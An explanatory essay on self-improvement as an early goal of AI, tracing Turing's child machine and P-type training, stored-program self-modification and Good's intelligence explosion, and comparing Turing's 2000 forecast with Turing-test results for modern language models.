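# Self-improvement as an early goal of artificial intelligence, from Turing's child machine to Good's ultraintelligent machine

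## What did it mean in the 1950s for a machine to improve itself?

In artificial intelligence, self-improvement means that a machine gets better at some task through its own operation, without a person rewriting it. The aim is as old as the field. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing suggested building a simple machine and teaching it as one teaches a child. By 1965 the statistician I. J. Good was arguing that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Between 1950 and 1965, a few researchers proposed other ways for machines to improve themselves, and two of them, both at IBM, wrote programs to try the idea out.

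Part of the appeal was saving labour. Arthur Samuel, an IBM engineer, worked in his spare time on a program that played checkers (draughts). In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), he complained that nobody understood the principles of learning well enough to leave any of the work to the computer, so programmers had to spell out every method of solution in full, which was slow and expensive. He thought a computer that learned from experience would eventually spare them much of that work.

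John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon wrote the 1955 proposal for a summer of research at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. They called the subject "artificial intelligence", the name it has kept. Richard Friedberg published his experiments at IBM in two parts, the second with two colleagues.

| Year | Who | What |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | Turing | Proposal to educate a simple "child machine" |
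| 1955 | McCarthy, Minsky, Rochester and Shannon | Dartmouth proposal, with self-improvement among its problems |
| 1958 and 1959 | Friedberg and colleagues | Program that altered the instructions of another, simulated program |
| 1959 | Samuel | Checkers program that improved with play |
| 1965 | Good | Argument for an "intelligence explosion" |

The researchers involved formed a small circle. Good had worked with Turing on codebreaking during the war, and in December 1958 he gave a lecture at an IBM laboratory, which the company printed as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959). Rochester worked at IBM.

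### Instructions kept as numbers

All these people had the stored-program computer in mind. The first large electronic computers, the British Colossus of 1944 and the American ENIAC of 1945, did not hold their programs in memory. The University of Auckland's *Alan Turing* describes how people had to re-route cables and set switches by hand to prepare one for a new task. The machine's wiring determined what it did, and no calculation inside it could change that wiring.

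A stored-program computer keeps its instructions in the same memory as its data. Turing compared the machine to a human computer, which in 1950 could still mean a clerk who did sums for a living. The machine's store replaces both the clerk's paper and the clerk's book of rules. An "executive unit" does the individual operations, and a "control" makes the machine carry out the instructions in the right order. The instructions themselves are numbers. In Turing's example, 6809430217 means "add the number in position 6809 to the number in position 4302, and put the result back in 4302". The first eight digits give the two positions, and 17 is the code for this sort of addition.

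The American designers had reached the same arrangement a few years earlier. *Preliminary discussion of the logical design of an electronic computing instrument* (Burks, Goldstine and von Neumann, 1946) first distinguishes a memory for numbers from a memory for instructions, then observes that a single memory can hold both if the instructions are written in a numerical code and the machine can tell them from numbers. The historical record suggests that the motive was speed, not self-improvement. A 1945 description of the ENIAC, quoted in Shustek's *Message from Len Shustek re Stored Program*, recommends storing instructions like numbers so that the machine could fetch them fast enough.

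Once an instruction is a number, a program can do arithmetic on it. Suppose a program has to add up a hundred numbers in positions 6809 to 6908. The programmer could write a hundred addition instructions, or he could write one, 6809430217, and follow it with an instruction that adds 1,000,000 to it. The result, 6810430217, is the same addition instruction for the next position, and the machine can repeat this loop until it reaches the end of the list. Burks and colleagues provided an instruction for this, a "partial substitution", which replaces only the part of another instruction that gives a memory location. They had in mind a program that looks up values in a table and has to calculate which entries it needs.

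Turing's *Lecture on the Automatic Computing Engine* (1947), about a computer he was designing for Britain's National Physical Laboratory, contains a similar trick. A program repeats a calculation until the error is small enough. On each round it computes a quantity that is 0 while the error is too large and 1 once it is small enough, and adds that quantity to the instruction where the program branches. Adding 1 turns the instruction into a different one, which takes the program out of the loop.

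Programs that altered themselves were ordinary engineering before anyone tried to make them intelligent. The University of Manchester's *Stored-program Computers* (1997) describes self-alteration as the benefit people saw at once when the Manchester team got its memory working in 1948, and as a necessity on such primitive equipment. *The Architecture of IBM's Early Computers*, by IBM engineers Bashe, Buchholz and colleagues (1981), describes IBM's Selective Sequence Electronic Calculator, also of 1948, as the first working computer that could treat its stored instructions exactly like data, modify them and act on the result. The two accounts are compatible, since the IBM machine held most of its information on loops of paper tape and the Manchester one ran its program from electronic memory.

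In the 1947 lecture, Turing went well beyond loops and asked his audience to imagine a machine whose instructions could modify themselves if good reason arose. After the machine had run for some time, its instructions might have changed beyond recognition but still do useful work, perhaps the original job much more efficiently. He compared such a machine to a pupil who had learnt much from his master and added much more by his own work, and he thought one would have to credit it with intelligence.

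He said that letting a machine alter its own instructions provides a mechanism for learning from experience, but that "this of course does not get us very far". In the loops of the 1940s, the programmer had worked out beforehand what each alteration would do. To improve itself, a machine has to find alterations that nobody has worked out in advance, and it needs some way to tell the good ones from the bad. Most will be bad, since changing a random digit of 6809430217, for example, would probably produce an instruction that adds the wrong number or writes over something the program needs.

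### Three things the word covered

In the 1950s, researchers used words such as "learning" and "self-improvement" for three different things. A program that plays noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) can illustrate all three.

The first kind of self-improvement is learning from experience. A noughts-and-crosses program can do this by storing a number for each of the nine squares and always moving to the free square with the highest number. After a win it adds 1 to the number of every square it occupied, and after a loss it subtracts 1. After a few hundred games, the number for the centre will probably be well above the numbers for the edges, and the program will play better. The improvement is entirely in the nine numbers, because the program's instructions, including the rule for adding and subtracting, are still exactly as the author wrote them.

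A self-modifying program changes its own instructions. Suppose a program plays noughts and crosses by working down a list of rules: block the opponent's line if there is one to block, otherwise complete a line of its own, otherwise take any free square. The order is wrong, because a player who can win immediately has no need to block. Suppose the program also has a routine that occasionally swaps two rules, plays a hundred games with the new order and keeps it if the results are better. Before long the winning move will probably come first, and the stored program will differ from the one its author wrote. In 1950 Turing wrote that a machine could help to make up its own programs, predict the effect of alterations in its own structure, and change its programs after observing the results of its own behaviour. He called these "possibilities of the near future, rather than Utopian dreams".

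In successor design, the machine produces another machine or a complete new version of itself. The noughts-and-crosses program would write a second program, perhaps one that works through every possible continuation before it moves, and play a match against it. The winner would be used from then on. A computer that designed the circuits of a faster computer would be doing the same thing in hardware. The noughts-and-crosses process would soon stop, because playing the game better would not help a program write programs. But if the successor were also a better designer, its own successor might be better still. Good's 1965 argument starts from that possibility.

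The boundary between the first two kinds is not perfectly sharp. On a stored-program computer the nine numbers and the list of instructions sit in the same memory, and one could reasonably call the numbers instructions in another notation. Turing himself remarked that mechanism and writing were, for his purposes, "almost synonymous". Good defined learning broadly enough to include both, as any change of procedure in the light of experience that tends to improve the procedure. Still, it is usually easy to see what the programmer fixed and what he left open to change, and this is the test to apply to every proposal and experiment in the table. The distinction matters because success in one kind is weak evidence about the others. A program that tunes a few numbers very well gives little reason to expect that a program can usefully rewrite itself, and even less that it can design a better one.

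### Reward, punishment and blame

Reinforcement, one of two ideas that run through all the experiments, is the strengthening or weakening of a behaviour by reward or punishment. Turing pointed out that his definition of it for machines does not presuppose feelings. One builds the machine so that whatever happened shortly before a punishment signal is unlikely to happen again, and whatever led up to a reward signal becomes more likely. The noughts-and-crosses program uses reinforcement in this sense when it adds points after a win and subtracts them after a loss.

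Credit assignment, as it later became known, is the problem of working out which earlier steps deserve credit or blame for a result. A program that loses at noughts and crosses through one bad move takes a point off every square it occupied, including the sensible ones, and such mistakes tend to average out only over many games. In checkers, dozens of moves may separate a blunder from the defeat it causes, so the final result alone is a very poor guide to which moves were bad. This is one reason Samuel had his program score positions during the game, chiefly by counting pieces.

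### The machines they had

Turing moved to the University of Manchester in 1948, the year its first stored-program computer, a small experimental machine nicknamed "Baby", ran. Its first program, on 21 June, had 17 instructions, according to the Computer History Museum's *The Stored Program*. The program ran for 52 minutes and did 3.5 million calculations, or about 1,100 a second, according to the University of Manchester's *How a 70-year-old 'Baby' changed the face of modern computing* (2018).

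The team had a full-scale successor by 1949. Turing's paper listed the Manchester machine's memory as 64 magnetic tracks of 2,560 binary digits each, eight electronic tubes of 1,280 each, and about 300 digits of miscellaneous storage. The total was about 174,380 binary digits, or roughly 22 kilobytes, of which the electronic tubes held only about 6 per cent. Turing called the machine one of the slower ones of its day, but he wrote a program for it that used only 1,000 units of its storage and answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to predict from the answers how it would reply to a number they had not tried.

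Friedberg and Samuel used the IBM 704, which came out in 1954. Its memory held 4,096 to 32,768 words of 36 binary digits, all in fast magnetic cores, according to Bashe and colleagues. The smallest version therefore held about 147,000 digits, a little less than the Manchester machine's total, and the largest about 1.2 million. The ChessProgramming.org page *IBM 704* gives its speed as about 40,000 instructions a second. The machine also had three index registers, small special-purpose stores that automatically changed the address in an instruction as a loop repeated. Programmers no longer had to rewrite an instruction just to step through a list, so a 704 program that altered its own instructions was more likely to do so for some deeper purpose.

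These were tight limits for research on learning. Samuel usually allowed his program about 30 seconds a move, or about 1.2 million instructions at the 704's speed, and he had to stop its look-ahead at 20 moves because that filled the memory set aside for it. In the 1947 lecture, Turing had hoped that a few million digits of storage would allow real progress, especially if the machine kept to a limited field such as chess. Even the largest 704 had less core memory than that.

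## How did Turing propose to educate a child machine?

In 1950 Turing thought computers would soon have enough memory for intelligence, and that the hard part would be writing the program. The last section of *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* discusses how to prepare a computer for the imitation game, his test in which an interrogator tries to tell a machine from a person by typed conversation. He hoped to see machines do well at the game by the end of the century.

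Estimates of the brain's storage ran from 10^10 to 10^15 binary digits. Turing leaned towards the low end, and he believed that the higher kinds of thinking used only a very small fraction of this storage and that most of it probably held visual impressions. He would have been surprised if a machine needed more than 10^9 digits to play the imitation game satisfactorily, at least against a blind man. That was half of what he reckoned the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* held. Existing techniques could provide 10^7 digits, nearly sixty times the store of the Manchester machine. He was not worried about speed, because the parts of a computer that correspond to nerve cells already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells do.

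Somebody would have to write the 10^9 digits, though. Turing produced about 1,000 digits of program a day, so the job would have taken him a million days. He estimated that about sixty people could do it in fifty years if "nothing went into the waste-paper basket". That assumes each person works about 333 days a year. At 250 days a year, the job would need eighty people. Turing drily remarked that "some more expeditious method seems desirable".

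This calculation is weak because the figure of 10^9 is a guess about brains. If the game needed a tenth as much storage, six people could do the work, and if it needed ten times as much, it would take six hundred. The calculation also counts every digit as a programmer's work, although part of the store would presumably hold plain facts, which a typist could copy from an encyclopaedia much faster than a programmer could write a program of the same length. But even a much smaller total would have been a daunting amount of programming in 1950.

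### A notebook from the stationer's

In Turing's account, an adult mind comes from its initial state at birth, its education, and its other experience. He suggested writing a program for a child's mind and then educating it, instead of having sixty programmers write an adult mind directly. He guessed that a child's brain is something like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and he hoped there was so little mechanism that something like it would be easy to program. As a first approximation, he assumed that educating the machine would take about as much work as educating a child.

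If he was right about that, education would save a great deal of work. In a 1948 report, Turing had estimated that a university graduate has had twenty years or more of contact with other people. One tutor teaching one machine full-time for twenty years would do twenty years of work, compared with 3,000 for the programmers, so education would take 1/150 as much work. This calculation leaves out other experience, which Turing had named as one source of the adult mind but did not return to after dividing the problem into the child program and the education process.

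Turing did not expect to find a good child program at the first attempt. The experimenter would have to teach one machine, see how well it learned, then try another and see whether it was better or worse. Turing compared this to evolution, with the structure of the child machine as the hereditary material, changes to it as mutations, and the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He hoped it would be faster than evolution, because survival of the fittest is a slow way of measuring advantages and an intelligent experimenter can judge more quickly. The experimenter also does not have to rely on random mutations, because if he can trace the cause of a weakness, he can probably think of a change that will fix it.

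Turing did not discuss how long each trial would take, which seems to me the biggest gap in his plan.

If the experimenter had to wait twenty years to see how each pupil turned out, fifty years would allow only two complete trials, one after the other. So the method depends on recognising a good learner early in its education, or on teaching many machines at once. It also relies on the experimenter to design each successor, although the child machine learns from experience.

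The machine could not be taught in quite the same way as a normal child. It would have no legs, so nobody could ask it to go out and fill the coal scuttle, and if it went to school the other children would make fun of it. Turing thought this did not matter much, because Helen Keller, the American writer who lost her sight and hearing in infancy, had shown that education is possible as long as teacher and pupil can communicate with each other by some means.

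### Training a machine on paper

Turing wrote that he had experimented with a child machine that learned by reward and punishment. He had taught it a few things, but by a method "too unorthodox" for him to call the experiment a real success. Copeland and Proudfoot (1996), in *On Alan Turing's Anticipation of Connectionism*, identify it as the "P-type" machine from *Intelligent Machinery*, Turing's 1948 report for the National Physical Laboratory. In his later introduction to Turing's 1950 paper, Copeland says only that it was "probably" this machine. The report was first published in 1968, and Copeland reprinted it in *The Essential Turing* (2004).

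"Intelligent Machinery" contains an early version of the argument for a child machine. Turing wrote that it would be unfair to expect a machine straight from the factory to compete with a graduate, because other people have been modifying the graduate's behaviour for twenty years. He called such outside influence "interference". He considered building a complete artificial man, with television cameras, microphones and wheels, that would roam the countryside and find things out for itself. He thought this was probably the "sure" way to produce a thinking machine, but that it was too slow and impracticable, and dangerous to the ordinary citizen. He settled for a brain more or less without a body, which would start with very little ability to follow orders and acquire it through interference that mimicked education.

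Turing's model of the untaught brain was what he called an unorganised machine, which is built largely at random. The simplest kind, the A-type, is a network of identical units, each taking its inputs from two units picked at random. At every tick of a central clock, a unit switches to 0 if both its inputs were 1 at the previous tick, and to 1 otherwise. The B-type adds a switch to every connection, so that a teacher can turn connections on and off. Turing claimed that a B-type with enough units could do any required job, given enough time. Copeland and Proudfoot point out that this is false of the machine as he defined it, because it cannot compute some simple functions, such as one that gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They fix this by putting two of the switches in each connection.

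The P-type is a different sort of machine, with a list of states and two special inputs, one for pleasure and one for pain. In each state it performs an action and then consults a control symbol, 0 or 1, which determines the next state. At the start most of the control symbols are missing. Copeland and Proudfoot give this example, which simplifies one of Turing's own (the last column follows from his rule for working out the next state):

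| State | Action | Control symbol | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | missing | 2 if the symbol is 0, 3 if it is 1 |
| 2 | B | 0, definite | 4 |
| 3 | B | 1, tentative | 2 |
| 4 | A | missing | 3 if the symbol is 0, 4 if it is 1 |
| 5 | B | 1, definite | 1 |

Suppose the machine starts in state 2. It does B, moves to state 4 and does A. State 4 has no control symbol, so the machine picks one at random, say 0, and enters it as tentative. That takes it to state 3, where it does B and goes back to state 2. Left alone, it will now repeat B, A, B for ever. If the teacher likes this pattern, he gives a pleasure signal, which makes every tentative entry definite. If he dislikes it, he gives a pain signal, which cancels every tentative entry, and the machine has to pick again when it next reaches those states. If it then picks 1 in state 4, it will stay there and repeat A until another pain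 signal arrives.

This is the credit assignment problem in a very pure form. A pain signal erases all the tentative entries, including any good ones. A pleasure signal makes them all definite, including any mistakes, and pain has no effect on definite entries. A teacher who rewards the machine too early therefore makes its mistakes permanent. In 1950 Turing remarked that learned processes never give complete certainty of result, because if they did, nobody could unlearn them. The P-type's definite entries do give certain results, and they cannot be unlearned.

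Turing trained a P-type machine on paper, working through the rules by hand. He thought it was probably possible, though not easy, to turn a plain P-type into a universal machine, which can do the work of any other computing machine given a suitable description. He succeeded after adding an external memory tape, but found the result "perhaps a little disappointing" because the training was not enough like teaching a child. According to Copeland and Proudfoot, the method required considerable intelligence from the trainer, and the experiments "were not a success" as a search for general teaching policies.

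Turing had planned to go further once computers were available. He would program both the machine and a definite teaching policy into a computer, let them run for some time, and then break in like an "inspector of schools" to see what progress the pupil had made. By the time he had a real computer to use, at Manchester, his interests had moved to biological growth. Copeland and Proudfoot think he was also missing a technical idea. The training methods that later worked on networks adjust numerical weights a little at a time, so the network gradually approaches the right behaviour, whereas a switch in a B-type changes all at once. The P-type's entries also change all at once.

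About fifty years later, Rouly programmed a P-type. *Artificial Intelligence Using P-Type Unorganised Machines* describes a simulated mouse that had to find food in an enclosure by smell, with reduced hunger counting as pleasure. None of the 255 control mice, which could smell but not learn, survived. Most of the 255 mice with P-type controllers also failed, and several were marginally successful. Three learnt to stay near the food and not to explore, and did so well that Rouly stopped them for lack of time at around 20,000 movements, against an average of 2,870 for the group. The method can therefore work without a clever trainer, but only about one mouse in a hundred learnt well, and Rouly had helped them by supplying a library of ready-made behaviours that was not in Turing's design.

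### Orders as well as rewards

By 1950 Turing thought that rewards and punishments could be only part of the teaching. If the teacher has no other way to communicate, the amount of information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. His example was a child who would end up "very sore indeed" after learning to recite "Casabianca", a poem that generations of British schoolchildren had to memorize, purely by guessing at the text and receiving a blow for every wrong guess.

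The arithmetic supports Turing's claim. With a 26-letter alphabet, a pupil who learns a 1,000-letter poem through yes-or-no questions, halving the possibilities each time, needs nearly five questions per letter, or about 4,700 in all, and roughly half the answers will be no. Filling a store of 10^9 digits this way, at one signal a second without a break, would take about 32 years.

Turing proposed adding "unemotional" channels of communication. The teacher would first use rewards and punishments to teach the machine to obey orders in some language, such as a symbolic one, and would then send orders in that language through these channels. A single order can carry as much information as many rewards, so the machine would need far fewer of them.

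Turing was undecided about how much to build into the child machine. One could make it as simple as possible, or one could program in a complete system of logical inference. In that case most of its memory would hold definitions and propositions, each with a status such as well-established fact, conjecture, or statement given by an authority. Some propositions would be "imperatives", which the machine would carry out automatically as soon as they counted as well established. If the teacher says "Do your homework now", the machine records as a fact that the teacher said so. If it also holds as a fact that everything the teacher says is true, it can infer the imperative and start the homework.

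Turing thought the most important imperatives were those that tell the machine which rule of logic to apply next. At any point in an argument many steps are permissible, and choosing well among them "make[s] the difference between a brilliant and a footling reasoner". The teacher would supply some of these imperatives, and the machine might produce others by induction from its own experience, such as a rule against using a method once another has proved quicker. Such a machine would improve its own reasoning, at least a little. But a complete system of logic is much more than "rather little mechanism", and Turing did not say how he would reconcile the two.

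Turing recognized that a learning machine may seem paradoxical, because its rules of operation are supposed to describe how it will react whatever happens to it, yet learning seems to change them. He answered that the complete rules stay the same, and that the rules that change in learning are "of a rather less pretentious kind, claiming only an ephemeral validity". In the P-type, the rules about pleasure and pain stay the same, and only the entries in the table change. He suggested a parallel with the Constitution of the United States, presumably because ordinary laws change while the rules for making them stay in place.

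Finally, he thought it wise to give a learning machine a random element, as the P-type has when it picks its missing symbols. He saw learning as a search for some form of behaviour that will satisfy the teacher. Random guessing may try the same thing twice, but a systematic search may have to get through an enormous block of possibilities that contains no solution. He illustrated this with the problem of finding a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. The example doesn't support his case for guessing, because the only answer is 81. Starting from 51, a systematic search finds it on the 31st try, while random guessing takes about 150 tries on average. Turing's argument depends on there being many satisfactory solutions, which he thought was probably true of behaviour.

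### Would it take as much work as a child?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are the closest thing so far to a machine that learned to converse like an adult. They start with random numbers and learn by predicting the next word of a text, then adjusting those numbers to make the word that actually follows more likely. This avoids the difficulty with "Casabianca", because the correct word carries much more information than a yes or a no.

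Large language models learn from far more words than a child does. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) puts their usual training data at trillions of words, and a developmentally realistic amount at roughly 10 million to 100 million. Each trillion words is therefore 10,000 to 100,000 times what a child gets. At about 48 binary digits a word, a trillion words equal roughly 24,000 copies of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, Turing's unit of comparison.

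Turing assumed that educating the machine would take about as much work as educating a child, which may have been too pessimistic. A language model trains on text that millions of people wrote for other reasons, and people teach it directly mainly at the end, by writing examples and choosing between its answers. It learns less from each sentence than a person does, but makes up for this by reading far more text, far faster, a possibility Turing had not considered. He was also too pessimistic about language, since language models learnt English mostly from text. In 1948 he thought that learning languages would be the most impressive field for a machine, but that it probably depended too much on sense organs and movement to be feasible. In 1950 he suggested trying it anyway, by giving the machine the best sense organs that money could buy and having a teacher point at things and name them.

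The BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023, comes closer to Turing's proposal. Entrants train a language model on fewer than 100 million words, or fewer than 10 million in a smaller track, and compete on tests of grammar and other abilities. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced a fourth round that adds Dutch and Chinese to English. The number of words is realistic for a child, but the content is less so. According to *BabyBabelLM* (2025), only 39 per cent of the text in the first round was of a kind that a child might encounter, and the rest came from sources such as Wikipedia.

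Some of the work around the challenge has tried teaching in something like Turing's sense. One track lets a small model learn by interacting with a larger one, which takes the place of the human teacher. If the larger model was trained on trillions of words, the small model benefits indirectly from far more text than any child encounters. The results of teaching through conversation and rewards have been modest. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) reports that neither dialogue nor "developmentally inspired reinforcement learning" was enough to make a small model communicative.

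Turing hoped that a child machine could start with little mechanism, like a fairly blank notebook, and still learn from a child's education. These two hopes conflict. *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) argues that when a model gets only a child's amount of language, its built-in biases dominate the result. These biases come from its architecture, its starting values and the procedure that adjusts them. They matter much less when a model is trained on trillions of words. A child machine with little mechanism will therefore probably need far more than a child's education, and someone would have to find the right mechanism before a machine could learn from a child's education alone.

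### Learning from the world

Language models learn mainly by training on a huge amount of human data, and they get no experience of their own during that stage. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) want to change this. Richard Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and David Silver, his former doctoral student, led Google DeepMind's work on it. They accept that training on human data has produced very general systems, but they predict that a new generation of agents will reach superhuman ability by learning mainly from experience.

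NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025) reports that Sutton, in a 2025 talk, showed a video of an infant crawling around a play area and examining his toys, and said that people can generate new knowledge through experience in a way that language models cannot. Like Turing, he favours starting with little built-in knowledge. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* summarises his 2019 essay as a claim that the biggest advances come from machines with massive computing power and minimal built-in knowledge. No one is teaching the infant in the video, so he is an example of the "other experience" that Turing named but left out of his plan.

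In the blog post *Entry #3*, Sans replies that Silver and Sutton dismiss profound challenges, rely on highly speculative terminology and risk giving a misleading picture of progress, perhaps because of a tendency to see machines as human. The complaint about terminology is partly fair, since "experience" covers both an infant's play and a program's score on a task, but it does not show that the method will fail.

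Turing's argument about rewards is a more specific objection. An agent that learns only whether it succeeded gets very little information from each attempt, however long the attempt took. Silver and Sutton can answer that an agent also observes what its actions do, which gives it something like Turing's unemotional channel. They can also point to fields where an agent can make many attempts quickly. Crouse (2025), in *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?*, connects their argument with AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that proves mathematical theorems. A computer can check each attempted proof automatically and start on the next one. An agent learning to treat patients or run a company might wait months for a single result, so getting so little information from each attempt would slow its learning much more.

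## What did Turing predict for the year 2000, and was he right?

Turing made his best-known forecast in 1950, a few pages before he described the child machine. He wrote that in about fifty years it would be possible to program computers with a storage capacity of about 10^9 binary digits to play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. He also believed that by the end of the century "the use of words and general educated opinion" would have changed so much that one could speak of machines thinking without expecting anyone to object.

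Turing's forecast covered memory, conversation and language, and the three parts did not all turn out the same way. None of them depended on the child-machine method. Turing claimed only that it would be possible to program such a computer, and he estimated that sixty people could do it by hand in the fifty years. He admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his view, and he thought the only really satisfactory support would come from waiting for the end of the century and doing the experiment.

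The interrogator questions a person and a machine and has to say which is which. If he is right in at most 70 games out of 100, as Turing predicted, he takes the machine for the human in at least 30. Guessing at random would make him wrong in about 50, so Turing was predicting a machine that interrogators could still identify much more often than by chance.

Turing's figure of 30 per cent after five minutes of questioning was a prediction, not his standard for thinking. As Copeland points out in his introduction to Turing's paper, the standard comes from a game with no machine in it, in which a man pretends to be a woman. The machine does well if it fools interrogators as often as the man does, and Turing never said how often that would be. *Who are you?* (2026), a study of models that imitate particular people, also treats the figure as a separate prediction. Many people have confused the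 prediction with the standard, which explains much of the dispute over the claims made in 2014.

### A billion binary digits

Turing's 10^9 binary digits are 125 megabytes, or about 5,700 times the storage capacity of the Manchester machine. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil, in *Turing's Prophecy*, estimated in the mid-1990s that the same money bought about 100 million times as much computer memory as in 1948. If that is roughly right, 10^9 digits were cheap well before 2000, and Turing was right that engineering would not be an obstacle.

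Turing seems to have been wrong about how much storage the game needs. One of the programs that have since beaten his figure for success in the game is LLaMa-3.1-405B, a language model from Meta with 405 billion adjustable numbers. At 16 binary digits each, these take up about 6.5 × 10^12 digits, or 6,500 times his storage estimate. Even if each number is rounded to 4 digits, the total is about 1,600 times his estimate. The larger total, 6.5 × 10^12, falls within the range of estimates that Turing quoted for the whole brain.

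This doesn't prove that 10^9 digits are too few. The experimenters who tested LLaMa were looking for the best-performing models, not the smallest adequate ones, and a much smaller program might reach 30 per cent.

### The contests of 2000 and 2014

The Loebner Prize, an annual contest in which judges held typed conversations with programs and people, was the obvious test of Turing's prediction in 2000. The contest was to end once a program won its grand prize, according to a passage quoted in Texas A&M University's course slides *Can Machines Think?*. The programs entered in 2000 did not fulfil the prediction, so this part of Turing's forecast had not come true by its date.

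Few people in the field would have been surprised that Turing's prediction failed. In a review for the paper's fiftieth anniversary, *The Turing Test*, French (2000) described how the unbridled optimism of the 1960s had given way to recognizing "the immense difficulties that still lie ahead". Before the deadline, Kurzweil had written in a piece from Kurzweil Technologies that Turing would almost certainly miss it. He expected success between 2020 and 2070, which would make Turing's fifty years too short by a factor of 1.4 to 2.4.

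In June 2014 the organisers of a contest at the Royal Society in London announced that a program had finally passed the Turing test. Each judge typed to a hidden person and a hidden machine side by side for five minutes. The winning program posed as Eugene Goostman, a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, and 33 per cent of the thirty judges took it for the human. According to an OpenMind article about the transcripts, the event involved more tests than any before it, and some interrogators were sure that a real person was a machine.

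The philosopher Diane Proudfoot, in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, denies that Goostman passed the Turing test, and she is right if passing means meeting Turing's standard for thinking. But the program's disguise as a foreign child who knows little and writes poor English is not a good reason to disqualify it, because Turing said in 1952 that the machine could use "all sorts of tricks" to seem more human. Goostman's 33 per cent does exceed Turing's figure, fourteen years late, but it represents only ten judges. If two of them had decided differently, the result would have been 27 per cent, so the margin is too thin to carry much weight.

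### The language models

In a 2023 test, more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or a language model and then had to say which it was. According to *Who are you?*, only 60 per cent of those paired with a model got it right. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) found that the best version of OpenAI's GPT-4 passed as human in 49.7 per cent of games, compared with 22 per cent for ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple rules, and 66 per cent for real people. In a similar later test, reported in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones, Rathi and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 reached 54 per cent.

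These tests differed from Turing's game because each interrogator talked to a single partner. A credulous interrogator could call every partner human, which would count in the machine's favor. In Turing's version, the interrogator has to choose which of two partners is human.

Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran the game as Turing described it. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at their university, UC San Diego, and 158 people through Prolific, a website that pays research participants. Each participant played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator had a split screen with a conversation on each side, could send one message of up to 300 characters at a time, and had five minutes to decide which witness was the person.

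All the language models were told to convince the interrogator that they were human. Some also got a "persona" prompt to behave like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The table gives the percentage of games in which the interrogator chose the machine as the human. There were 1,023 games in all.

| Machine witness | Undergraduates | Prolific | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
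| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69 | 76 | 73 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45 | 65 | 56 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26 | 47 | 38 |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28 | 42 | 36 |
| ELIZA | 18 | 27 | 23 |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17 | 25 | 21 |

Both models with a persona easily exceeded Turing's 30 per cent in both groups. Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 more often than the real person, and the difference was statistically significant. The second part of the forecast therefore came true, about 23 years late if one counts the tests of 2023. That makes Turing's fifty years too short by a factor of about 1.5, near the lower end of Kurzweil's range.

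Other tests from 2026 mostly had similar results, at least for typed conversation. In *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), judges questioned a language model in Finnish, which the researchers had expected to make imitation harder. In 36 games, the judges' final verdict was right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided 3 times. The sample is small, but even with a generous allowance for chance, the judges' success rate is below 70 per cent. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) put 17 people and 19 models into group discussions where all of them judged one another. Its results were more mixed, as participants still sometimes mistook models for people, but human traits remained identifiable.

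Machines have done worse in speech. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), human judges correctly classified about 84 per cent of the dialogues between a person and a speaking machine, so the machines fell well short of the 30 per cent in Turing's forecast. Turing had the players communicate by teleprinter to exclude voices, so this result does not count against him, but it does show how much the forecast's accuracy depends on that choice.

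### How much does 30 per cent show?

Turing's threshold of 30 per cent is low. ELIZA, a program he could nearly have run himself, won 20 of its 73 games in the Prolific group, and two more wins would have fulfilled his forecast for the end of the century.

Interrogators in the 1960s might have been much harder to fool with ELIZA. Jones and Bergen found that many people who judged ELIZA human did so because it did not behave like the AI they knew. One wrote, "I don't think AI would be so rude". An interrogator's verdict depends on what the machine does and on what the interrogator expects of machines, and these expectations change. So a score of 30 per cent today is not really the same achievement as it was in 2000.

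Scoring 50 per cent in a game with two witnesses is much more impressive, because the machine has to seem more human than a real person half the time. ELIZA's low score also shows that the interrogators were not just guessing.

Without the persona prompt, GPT-4.5 fell from 73 per cent to 36 and did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group. One could say that the people who wrote the prompt passed the test, not the model. Jones and Bergen answer that every AI system needs some instructions, including ELIZA, and that a model could be trained to behave this way without a prompt. Turing's wording supports them, since he predicted that it would be possible to program computers to play the game well, and writing a prompt is a way of programming a language model.

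Still, the models did not work out how to seem human, even after being told that this was the aim. Bergen, in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, says that they can appear humanlike but perhaps have less ability "to figure out what it would take". The comparison was also a little unfair to the human witnesses, who got no coaching. Jones and Bergen suggest that people might have matched GPT-4.5 if they too had been told to act like an introverted 19-year-old.

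The median five-minute conversation had eight messages, so the interrogator typically sent each witness about four. Interrogators made small talk in 61 per cent of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. Turing had imagined tougher questions, such as requests for a sonnet, a sum and a chess move. The witness in his example pauses for thirty seconds over the sum and gets it wrong by 100. Jones and Bergen's interrogators used similar clues, and some of their most accurate verdicts came from noticing that a witness did not know something any AI would know.

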